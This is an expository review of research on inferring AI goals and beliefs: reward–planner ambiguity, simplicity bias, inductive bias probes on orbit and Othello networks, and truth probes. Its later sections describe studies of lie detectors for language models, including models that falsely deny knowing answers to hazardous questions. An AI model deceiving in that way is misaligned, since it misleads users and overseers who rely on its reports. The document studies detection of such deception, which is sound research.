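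Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the intended pair and every other pair takes pages to write. Complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Which languages count as reasonable is an open problem. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that any set of probabilities can be described as a preference for simplicity, because someone can always devise a code that gives the most likely items the shortest names. Scorzato argues instead that the complexity of scientific models is the same in every language. Even if he is right, a measure that all languages share could rank the degenerate pairs as simplest.

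Ebtekar and colleagues suggest measuring description length relative to everything the learner can already access. A learner starting from nothing needs a long description to reproduce the text of *Hamlet*, but "Text of Hamlet" is enough for one who knows where to find a copy. By that standard, "wants to quit but gives in" may be a very short description for an observer who knows a lot about people, and that background knowledge would then be the main reason the observer reaches the right answer.

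Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the indifferent pair, because that pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone, or of the planner alone, fails because one half of every degenerate pair is trivial. Some people have suggested requiring the two halves to be equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this excludes the three standard pairs but still allows mixtures of them, such as a pair that is indifferent in some states and greedy in others.

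### Ways around the result

The most common reply is to assume the agent is somewhat rational. Inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behavior, usually fixes the planner in advance by assuming that the agent acts optimally, or that it is "noisily rational" and chooses better actions more often than worse ones. If we assume Sam chooses optimally, we get the greedy reading, in which he likes smoking whenever he can see his cigarettes.

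*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyzes two difficulties with this approach. Several rewards usually fit the same behavior even when the planner is fixed, and the fixed planner is always a somewhat inaccurate model of people. For example, most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, although a large body of behavioral research suggests that they don't. Skalse and Abate also describe experiments by Lawrence Chan and others in which a wrong planner led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate one led to smaller errors.

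The ambiguity that remains under a fixed planner is often manageable. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that if the effects of actions differ enough between the observed environments, an inferred reward will carry over to new ones, even though the observer can't uniquely identify the true reward. Errors about the planner are harder to handle. Training gives some reason to expect a network to be competent, but only on the training distribution. Its competence is least certain in new situations, where a developer most wants to know its goal.

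Armstrong and Mindermann's own remedy is to add what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must already share some of these, because people often agree about what others want and couldn't have learned to do so from observation alone. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead proposes learning the link between behavior and reward from examples. Researchers would collect behavior on tasks with known rewards and train a system to infer the reward from the behavior. This relies on a bridging assumption, that a new agent will turn its goals into actions in the same way as the agents in the examples. By the counting argument, the examples can't guarantee that. But researchers can test the assumption on more agents with known goals, and it could fail, so it is a better scientific hypothesis than a blanket assumption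 of rationality.

The theorem also doesn't cover evidence from inside the agent, since the observer sees only the finished policy. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two missing tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which is consistent with two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

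Looking at Alice's algorithm could settle the matter. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. This works only if the variable labeled as her chance of winning really represents that. A network's activations aren't labeled, so researchers have to decide what they represent, and may have a lot of freedom in doing so. A network might also have no separate planner and reward.

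Finally, a developer might try only to predict behavior, without identifying the goal. This is trivial for an observer who knows the whole policy, because all the readings of Sam make the same predictions. But real observers know only part of a policy, and the degenerate pairs can't help them predict the rest, because writing down the greedy reward for a new state requires already knowing what the agent does there.

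*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how far prediction can go if the agent has a causal model of the world, the model is right about the effects of each decision in the training environment, and the agent maximizes a utility the observer can see. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. In training, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. B works for all of these patients and A works for half of them. The AI then chooses for patients who all take a drug that sets their blood pressure to that level.

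For 60% of the original patients, the training data don't show what would have happened at that level. The AI's model might therefore imply that B will work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of the new group, and A for anywhere from 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so an AI that is right about everything in training could prefer either treatment. In this example, an observer could rule out A only if B's known lead were larger than the share of cases that training left open, but the lead is 20 percentage points and the share is 60%. Observing the AI in more environments can narrow the ranges. If the AI learns that something about its patients has changed, but not how, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

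These limits apply when the observer knows the agent's utility. Bellot and colleagues show that if the AI has its own internal measure of health, and nothing restricts how that measure relates to the visible one, an observer can infer nothing about its choices in new settings. A partial link between the two measures allows some inference. If the internal measure agrees at least 90% of the time when the visible one indicates health, the worst case for B's advantage over A drops from −0.4 to −0.64, where −1 would mean that the observer knows nothing. Predicting the AI's choices therefore still requires an assumption about its goal, but the observer only needs to know roughly how the goal relates to something measurable, rather than the goal itself.

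### Three kinds of simplicity

Discussions of whether training favors simple goals often run together the simplicity of three different things:

- **The function.** This is the network's whole mapping from inputs to outputs, and its simplicity is the length of the shortest program that computes it.
- **The parameters.** A network with small weights, or with mostly zero weights, is simple in this sense.
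- **The description of the goal.** "Get the coin" and "go right" are both short in English.

The first two are related. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) considers transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight with a fixed precision. For a function f of high Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the smallest total weight a network needs to compute f is proportional to K(f)/log₂ K(f). Part of the reason is that one can describe a network by listing the positions and values of its nonzero weights, so a network with few of them has a short description. But the theorem concerns the network with the smallest total weight, which training may not find. Musat also found that drawing weights at random, with a preference for small ones, doesn't seem to reproduce a simplicity prior over functions. This is compatible with the parentheses experiments of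 Li and colleagues, in which pressure toward small weights favored different rules at different depths.

How briefly people can state a goal has no fixed relation to either kind of simplicity. "Win at chess" takes three words, but a network that plays well has to encode a great deal of chess knowledge, because it can't search every line of play. A reward function often describes behavior far more compactly than the policy does, which is a good reason for researchers to look for one, but that compactness isn't evidence that the network stores the reward function.

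### What networks prefer

There is good evidence that ordinary networks favor simple functions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied the 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. They set a network's weights at random 100 million times, recorded which function it computed each time, and estimated each function's complexity with a compression method. A function's probability fell exponentially as its complexity rose. The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, so the two effects nearly canceled, and the random networks were about equally likely to compute a function of any given level of complexity.

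To test whether this bias makes networks generalize, the researchers weakened it by starting from larger random weights. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function, but this no longer offset the number of complex ones. They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the rest. The network with the weaker bias did much worse when the true function was simple, and both did badly when the function was very complex. A learner with no bias, which picked at random among the functions that fitted the training data, did no better than chance. An earlier version of the work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), reports a similar pattern for images of digits and everyday objects. It also cautions that simplicity is probably one of many biases in networks.

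Goldblum and colleagues found the same tendency in language models. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave much higher probability to number sequences that short formulas could generate, and this preference was stronger in larger versions. Language models with random weights shared the preference, so it can't come entirely from training text.

How much training itself contributes to a network's success seems to depend on the amount of data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared ordinary training with picking weights at random from all those that fit the training examples. With 30 to 600 training images, the advantage of ordinary training generally shrank as the number of images grew, which suggests that the architecture accounts for more of the success when there is more data. A bias toward simple functions is also not inevitable. *Sometimes less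 is more* (2026) mentions networks that were given special activation functions (the operations that units apply to their inputs) to bias them toward complex functions.

Such a bias can't identify a goal by itself. It favors some functions over others, and all five readings of Sam correspond to a single function. It can help to forecast which of several different functions a network will learn, but only in combination with facts about the data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner as choosing the rule p with the lowest total cost:

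L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the rule predicts imperfectly. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 extra bits per example, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.1. The shortcut needs fewer bits in total up to 2,250 examples, and the intended rule needs fewer after that. A third rule that took 5,000 bits to describe and needed no extra bits would have the smallest total beyond 40,000 examples.

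The researchers tested this by training networks to classify images of handwritten digits as smaller or larger than 5. The digit's color was a simple but unreliable clue, its shape was a more reliable one, and a watermark gave further information to any network that memorized many patterns. As the training set grew, the networks switched from one clue to another in the order the theory predicted. The same preference for simplicity can therefore lead a network to a shortcut, the intended rule, or a more complex rule that fails in new settings, depending on the amount of training data.

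If a similar trade-off governs reinforcement learning, it explains why more levels of the original CoinRun would not have helped. On those levels, "go right" and "get the coin" have the same D, so training favors the rule with the smaller L at every N. Moving the coin in some levels raises D for "go right", and training favors the intended rule, "get the coin", once the accumulated increase in D exceeds the difference in L.

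A researcher would need to know L for the particular network to make that forecast. Marty and colleagues note that L depends on the learning algorithm, which may have all sorts of prior knowledge built in. The problem of choosing a language therefore returns, because the architecture and training recipe now serve as the language. But a network's own "language" is a fact that experiments can investigate, and some fine-tuning studies have begun to measure how efficiently models represent narrow and general solutions to the same task.

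## Testing networks on worlds whose laws are known

In an artificial world, such as a simulated solar system or a board game, researchers can find out which rules a network favors by training it on a little new data and seeing how it generalizes. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) designed such a test, called the inductive bias probe, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Most probes in AI research read information off a network's activations, but this one looks only at the network's behavior after further training.

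The test is modeled on the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict the planets' positions. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applied to problems other than predicting orbits. A network that predicts orbits well may have learned Kepler's ellipses, Newton's law, or only a collection of tricks. Giving it a new problem might show which it has learned.

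### How the inductive bias probe works

The researchers first postulate a world model, which consists of a set of states and a rule φ that assigns each input x to a state φ(x). In the simplest world they used, something moves along a line with a few positions. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares this to a frog that jumps along a row of lily pads and calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it goes. The input is the list of calls and the state is the pad the frog ends up on, so "right" and "right, stay" belong to the same state.

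A dataset is consistent with the world model if its labels depend only on the state. To make one, the researchers give each pad a label of 0 or 1 at random and label some lists of calls accordingly. They fine-tune a copy of the network on this small dataset D and record its predictions m_D(x) for other lists. Then they start again with a fresh copy and new random labels. They don't score the predictions for accuracy, since a dataset may leave several extensions open. What they want to see is the network's inductive bias. If the network has learned the pads, it should favor functions that depend on the pads. Two measures capture this:

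R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

The probabilities are averages over random datasets and random pairs of inputs. R-IB, the inductive bias toward respecting state, is high if the network gives the same prediction for inputs in the same state. D-IB, the bias toward distinguishing state, is high if it tends to give different predictions for inputs in different states. In the invented example below, the frog starts on the first of five pads. Each row gives one fine-tuned copy's predictions for four new lists.

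| Labels in the dataset | "right" (pad 2) | "right, stay" (pad 2) | "right, right" (pad 3) | "right, right, stay" (pad 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad 2 = 1, pad 3 = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pad 2 = 1, pad 3 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pad 2 = 0, pad 3 = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pad 2 = 0, pad 3 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row contains two pairs of lists that end on the same pad, for eight pairs in all. The predictions agree in seven of them, so R-IB is 7/8, or 0.875. Each row also contains four pairs that end on different pads. The predictions agree in 14 of these 16 pairs, so D-IB is 1 − 14/16, or 0.125. A learner that correctly tracked the pads would get an R-IB of 1. Its D-IB would be 0.5, because two random labels match half the time. The network in the table usually makes the same prediction for lists that end on the same pad, but it rarely makes different predictions for lists that end on pad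 2 and pad 3.

Neither measure is much use alone. A network that always answers 1 has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of 0, while one that flips a coin for every list has a D-IB of 0.5, as good as that of a learner that knows the pads. (Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get.)

In a solar system, two inputs almost never share exactly the same state, so the researchers measure how well the prediction for one input predicts the prediction for another:

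I(x, x′) = −min_h E_D[ℓ(h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′))]

Here h is a function chosen from some allowed family to turn the first prediction into an estimate of the second, ℓ is the size of the error, and E_D is the average over datasets. They calculate the same quantity for an oracle, a learner that receives the true states and fits each dataset with the best allowed function of them. They then sort pairs of inputs by the oracle's value and average the network's values within each group. If the network extrapolates from the postulated states, its values match the oracle's. The oracle is also a check on the test, because a network's failure to generalize from so few labels would be uninformative if a learner with the true states couldn't do so either.

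### Orbits without a law of force

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets. The simulations followed Newton's laws but left out the planets' small pulls on one another. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, treated each bin as a word, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next word. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions. At 100 steps ahead, its squared error was still about a thousand times smaller than that of a baseline that assumes planets don't move.

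In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' masses and their relative positions and velocities. The researchers made 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of this state and fine-tuned the network on each. The results were far from the oracle's. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

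A second test used force itself, which Newton's law gives as F = Gm₁m₂/r² for two masses at a distance r. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the orbits of our own solar system, with the correct force supplied at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest badly. An oracle that only averaged the two most similar labeled states did well. They then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems and ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five random samples of its predictions. From the oracle's predictions, the search recovered Newton's law every time. From the network's, it found these:

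| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The five formulas probably differ because no short formula fits the network's predictions well, so the search settles on a different poor fit each time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample, but that goes a little too far, because all five samples come from one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. It is safer to conclude that the network's predictions do not follow anything like an inverse-square law. If they did, the search would be unlikely to leave distance out of three of the five formulas.

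The researchers also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other points were poor. This result is weak evidence about current models. But the three models had been trained on physics texts, and their poor predictions show that a model may be able to state Newton's law yet not use it to extend a list of numbers.

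### Legal moves in place of boards

Networks did well with few lily pads in the row and worse as the number rose from two to five. The transformer did worse than the older recurrent designs and related modern designs. With five pads, the transformer's R-IB was 0.48, compared with 0.78 for an LSTM, although both always predicted a legal move.

The researchers also used Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. The networks were given only lists of moves from 20 million games, and the postulated state was the whole board. In the probe, the networks had to extrapolate on openings that were all reorderings of the same ten moves, so a network couldn't score well just by detecting that two lists contained the same moves. After the original training, every network's top prediction was a legal move at least 99% of the time, but none came close to perfect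 scores on the probe.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping positions by their legal next moves. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and telling them apart does not immediately help a network predict moves. To check, they split D-IB into one part for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and another for pairs with different legal moves.

| Network (Othello) | R-IB | D-IB, same legal moves | D-IB, different legal moves |
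|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

All five networks were more likely to treat two boards alike if the boards allowed the same moves. The same pattern appeared on the lattice. On a row of five pads, the middle three allow all three moves, and networks tended to confuse them, as the invented network above does with pads 2 and 3. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often drew the wrong board, but one with the same legal moves as the correct board. Shared legal moves don't fully account for the networks' behavior, because the networks still distinguished many boards that had the same legal moves.

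What a network retains also seems to depend on whether training adjusts its computation to help with later predictions as well as the next one. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary Othello transformer with a "myopic" one, whose training adjusts the computation at each move only for its effect on the next prediction. The myopic network represented the board much less well. It also trained less stably and predicted moves less accurately, which may explain part of the gap.

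Vafa and colleagues trained networks to answer three new questions about the Othello board, such as which color had more discs. A transformer that had already learned to predict moves answered that question correctly 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights. Yet on the inductive bias probe the two had nearly the same R-IB, and the pretrained transformer had the lower D-IB (0.62 against 0.84). Learning to predict moves had evidently taught the transformer something useful about the board that the probe did not detect.

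The researchers report correlations of up to 0.97 between success on the new questions and a combined probe score, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), but don't say whether these are positive or negative. Their published figures imply that the relationship is negative, with higher-scoring networks doing worse, largely because of one untrained network with an extreme score. The correlations don't support their claim that networks with better probe scores adapt better to new tasks.

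### From ellipses to forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbital network's failure to the 7,000 bins. The network starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so at first neighboring positions are no more alike than distant ones, and it has to learn from the data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues searched these lists in the trained network that Vafa's team had released for a direction that matched the true coordinate. The best one had an R² of about 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. The network's map of space was so rough that a circular orbit became four blurred clumps. Such a map would make it hard to calculate distances, which Newton's law depends on.

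More data helps, but fine bins need a lot of it. In experiments with a simple oscillating point, Liu and colleagues found that the error of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

To fix this, they gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors then built up as the network predicted one step after another, and its planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network more robust to its own errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than networks that used bins.

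Whether the network represented the force or the ellipse more accurately still depended on how many past positions it received. With 100 positions, simple linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse from its activations with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues gave it only the last two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

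Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give both where the planet is and how fast it is moving. If r₀ is the previous position, r₁ the current one and Δt the time between them, the next position is approximately

r₂ ≈ 2r₁ − r₀ + a(Δt)², where a = −GM r₁/|r₁|³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it toward the star. Working out an ellipse from two points is less direct, so a network that receives only two is unlikely to learn to do it.

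This works because Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass. In the original data, the star's mass varied by a factor of ten and can't be calculated from two positions. A network would need at least a third position to calculate how sharply the path bends, so cutting the context to two steps would not have fixed the original network. Their evidence about forces also comes from activations, not from fine-tuning on new tasks, so it doesn't show whether the two-step network would pass the inductive bias probe.

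Still, the experiment shows how much a design choice can matter. The ellipse network made smaller errors than the force network, since a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Its theory was also correct, because Newton's law implies that a planet orbiting a single star moves in an ellipse. The two theories would make different predictions in other settings, for example if a second star passed by. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force network would do better in radically new situations.

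### What a failed test rules out

A poor score on the inductive bias probe shows that a network lacks Newton's laws only if a network that has a world model will use it when fine-tuned on a small dataset. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning can destroy the world model it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbital experiment and compared two ways of getting the force out of the network. One was to fine-tune all its weights, as Vafa's team had, and the other was to train a linear probe on its activations without changing the weights. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network's estimates. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network's own processing accounted for much of the first probe's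 accuracy.

Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning had made units in the deeper layers less informative about a planet's speed and its distance from the star, but no less informative about mass. They blame narrow data, since every fine-tuning example involved a star of the same mass. This explanation is plausible for the test on our own solar system, which has only one star. It is less convincing for the search for a formula, because Vafa's team fine-tuned the network for that task on 9,000 systems with stars of many masses.

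Fine-tuning can also err in the other direction, by making it look as if a network already contained information it did not contain. In a simulation of exploding stars, Internò and colleagues trained networks that predicted the explosion badly and had no readable trace of its energy. The probe's estimates of the energy were off by 140% on average, but after full fine-tuning the error was only 18%. The networks had apparently learned to predict the energy from the fine-tuning data.

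The two teams are partly answering different questions. Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as a learning procedure that takes in a dataset and returns a prediction function. If training on a new task erases what the network had learned about distance, that procedure does have a poor inductive bias toward Newton's laws. Internò and colleagues ask what the network contained before it was changed. The first question matters more to someone who plans to fine-tune a network for other tasks. The second is closer to asking whether the original network was a theory of orbits, although the network may never use the information that researchers can read from its activations.

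Duhem's problem arises again here, because a failed test counts against the postulated states, the fine-tuning procedure and the choice of labels together. The scores depend on how the network is fine-tuned as well as on the network itself. When Vafa and colleagues raised the number of labeled Othello examples from 10 to 500, the transformer's R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85.

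Even if the fine-tuning is harmless, a failed test rules out only the postulated world model. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the method can't discover which model a network is using. The legal-move result shows that researchers can still make progress by postulating a rival model and testing it. The Kepler result is another reason not to conclude that a network without Newton's theory has no theory at all. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* treats Kepler's step from tables of positions to an ellipse that generates them as a gain in understanding. A network that represents the ellipse has taken something like that step.

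Choosing what to postulate can be hard even in a game with fixed rules. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes transformers trained on several variants of Othello at once, in which the same list of moves can lead to different boards. The state postulated for such a network would have to include which variants are compatible with the moves so far, so a model that assigns one board to each list is the wrong standard.

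### Why values have no equally clear answer

Everyone agrees that Newton's law generated the orbit data, but there is no such agreement about the answers to moral questions. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the opinions of paid volunteers or experts. They think this is mostly a mistake because, outside extreme cases, reasonable people disagree about moral questions, and somebody has to combine their judgments into an answer key.

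Different ways of combining judgments give different results, and some give results that contradict each other. Suppose three people agree that an AI assistant should report a user's plan if and only if the plan is dangerous and a report would help. Ann believes both. Ben believes only that the plan is dangerous, and Cleo believes only that a report would help. A majority then believes the plan is dangerous and a majority believes a report would help, but a majority also opposes reporting. An answer key based on the majority's view of each question would contradict the principle all three accept.

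This disagreement would affect the first step of the inductive bias probe, choosing the states. For values, φ would have to group situations that are morally alike. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter would put killing a person and letting a person die in the same state, but many others would put them in different states. A network that treats the two cases differently would get a low R-IB score under the first grouping and might get a perfect score under the second.

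Researchers could still test several groupings to see which best matches a network's behavior. This would test a theory about the network without requiring anyone to decide which morality is correct. But they couldn't infer from a mismatch that the network had missed something about its training data, as they could in the orbital experiment, where Newton's law produced all the orbits. Language models learn from text written by people with conflicting values, so a model that fails to match one system of values may still have described its data well.

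Part of this method can be used even when the true laws are unknown. Snoswell and colleagues recommend checking whether a model gives consistent verdicts in morally similar situations, which 28 of the papers in their survey did. This is close to measuring R-IB, and it works best on pairs that nearly everyone would treat alike, such as the same dilemma with the people's names changed. If a model failed, it would have no stable rule at that point to discover, but it could pass with almost any values, including consistently cruel ones.

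## Reading commitments from a network's activations

Researchers can also look for a network's commitments without retraining it, by examining its activations. Internò and colleagues read the force on a planet from the activations of the orbital network, even though a fine-tuned copy of that network predicted force badly. Reading a model's goals this way is attractive because it might help researchers predict what the model will do in situations nobody has tried. But any such reading needs a bridging assumption that ties patterns of activation to something like a belief or a goal, and it is easy to adopt one that no result could contradict.

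### Probes and their controls

A probe is a small predictor trained to read a variable off a model's activations. To fit a linear probe for truth, researchers give the network statements that they know to be true or false and record the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, h. The probe then calculates the probability that a statement is true:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight in w and adding the results, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones, while the network's weights stay fixed. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and p depends on how far h lies along it. A simpler method uses the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones as the direction. With either method, the researchers test the result on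 statements they held back.

The best-known early success came from work on the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and others trained a transformer on lists of legal moves, then fitted probes to predict the disc on each square from the network's activations. Linear probes did badly, but small non-linear networks recovered the board well. Neel Nanda and others later found that linear probes also work if they classify discs as "mine" or "theirs" for the player about to move, instead of black or white. The first linear probes failed because the researchers chose the wrong variable, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is missing.

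Both teams also edited the activations to represent a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to match. These edits matter because a probe can read information that the network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme example, in which a neuron added to a language model is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. A probe could read gender perfectly from this neuron, but the neuron can't affect any output because it has no outgoing connections. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models learn to encode linguistic properties their task doesn't require, and that a probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily track how much a property matters to the model's behavior.

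A probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answers from the network's activations. A flexible probe with plenty of training data could memorize the right answer for each word. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, in which researchers give each word an arbitrary label, such as 7 for every "dog" and 2 for every "run". A probe can succeed at this task only by memorizing the labels. A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on the control task therefore provides little evidence about the network. Scores of 96% and 70% would be more informative.

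Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring description length instead. Suppose a sender wants to transmit 1,000 yes-or-no labels to a receiver who already has the activations. Without a probe, this takes 1,000 bits. With one, the sender transmits some labels in full, both sides train the same probe on them, and each later label takes only −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe assigned to it. Suppose two probes both reach 95% accuracy, with confidence to match, so that each later label takes about 0.29 bits on average. If one needs 50 labels to reach that level and the other needs 800, the totals are roughly 320 and 860 bits. The probes end up equally accurate, but the variable is much easier to extract in the first case.

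Both controls measure how readily a variable can be extracted. Neither can detect a neuron that leads nowhere.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

A "truth direction" would have to do more before anyone should call it a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

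| Standard | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the model should know the answer | "Paris is in France" reads as false |
| Coherence | The readings fit together logically and survive rephrasing | A statement and its negation both read as true |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading works across subjects | The method works for numbers but not for cities |
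| Use | The model relies on the state, in the way it would rely on a belief, to produce its output | Changing the state changes nothing |

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth, because other properties coincide with truth on any usable test set. Researchers can only use settled facts, which are also widely believed and easy to verify online. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes had trained on other negated sentences. Requiring coherence doesn't solve the problem, because a probe that detects "most Westerners believe this" would be nearly as consistent as one that detects "this is true".

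Testing the standard of use requires an intervention. If a model recommends an umbrella for a rainy day, researchers might shift its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" toward false and see whether it recommends a newspaper instead. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this is hard to test in general, because what a model does with a belief depends on what else it is trying to do, and even a model trying to deceive someone does better with true beliefs.

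These standards apply only partly to goals. Researchers can list facts that any well-trained model should believe, but there is no equivalent list of goals. Accuracy therefore has no obvious counterpart for goals unless someone deliberately gave the model the goal in question.

Tests show that existing probes are far from meeting the standards even for plain facts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models play characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 true and false answers. They then tried eight existing probes for truth, lies or deception. Many failed, especially when the true and false answers followed the same instruction to play the character, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognizing the instruction.

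To find out what the probes were tracking, the researchers built three datasets in which truth pointed one way and a suspected substitute the other:

- In the likelihood test, earlier examples rewarded wrong answers, which made a wrong answer the more probable continuation.
- In the persona test, the model played a character who privately believed something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- In the compliance test, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choice was between "(13)" and "[11]".

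Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. A new probe, trained partly on correct answers that broke an instruction, passed all three. This is progress, although the tests cover only the three substitutes the researchers thought of.

The persona results also depend on whose beliefs count. A probe that follows the flat-earther's opinions may be accurately tracking what the character believes. Von Klinski and colleagues count that as a failure because they define a lie by what the model asserts as an ordinary assistant. They chose this definition because users receive the same false content either way. It is sensible for a lie detector, but a different definition would change some of the scores.

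In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found a particularly clear example of misleading success in lie detection. They studied cases in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests had shown that it knows. They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is chance. For Llama 3.3, checking whether the reply denied knowledge gave 0.916 without using any activations. They therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers, all consisting of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." In this comparison, directions derived from honest and dishonest role-play scored no higher than the range covered by 1,000 random directions.

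They had more success with a direction for knowledge, which they built by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest answers on two models, only narrowly on a third, and not on a fourth. It may partly reflect the topics of the questions, since a text classifier could tell the two sets apart 95% of the time.

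*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), however, reports that truthfulness probes generalize well. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe fitted on plain text still ranked true statements above false ones in chat format, with scores of 0.92 and 0.99 on two models. But the second paper warns that its probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. Success on many datasets can't rule this out if the true statements are also the more likely ones in all of them. Similarly, a million levels with the coin on the right couldn't show whether the CoinRun agent had learned to reach the coin or just to move right.

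### Swapping a value between two inputs

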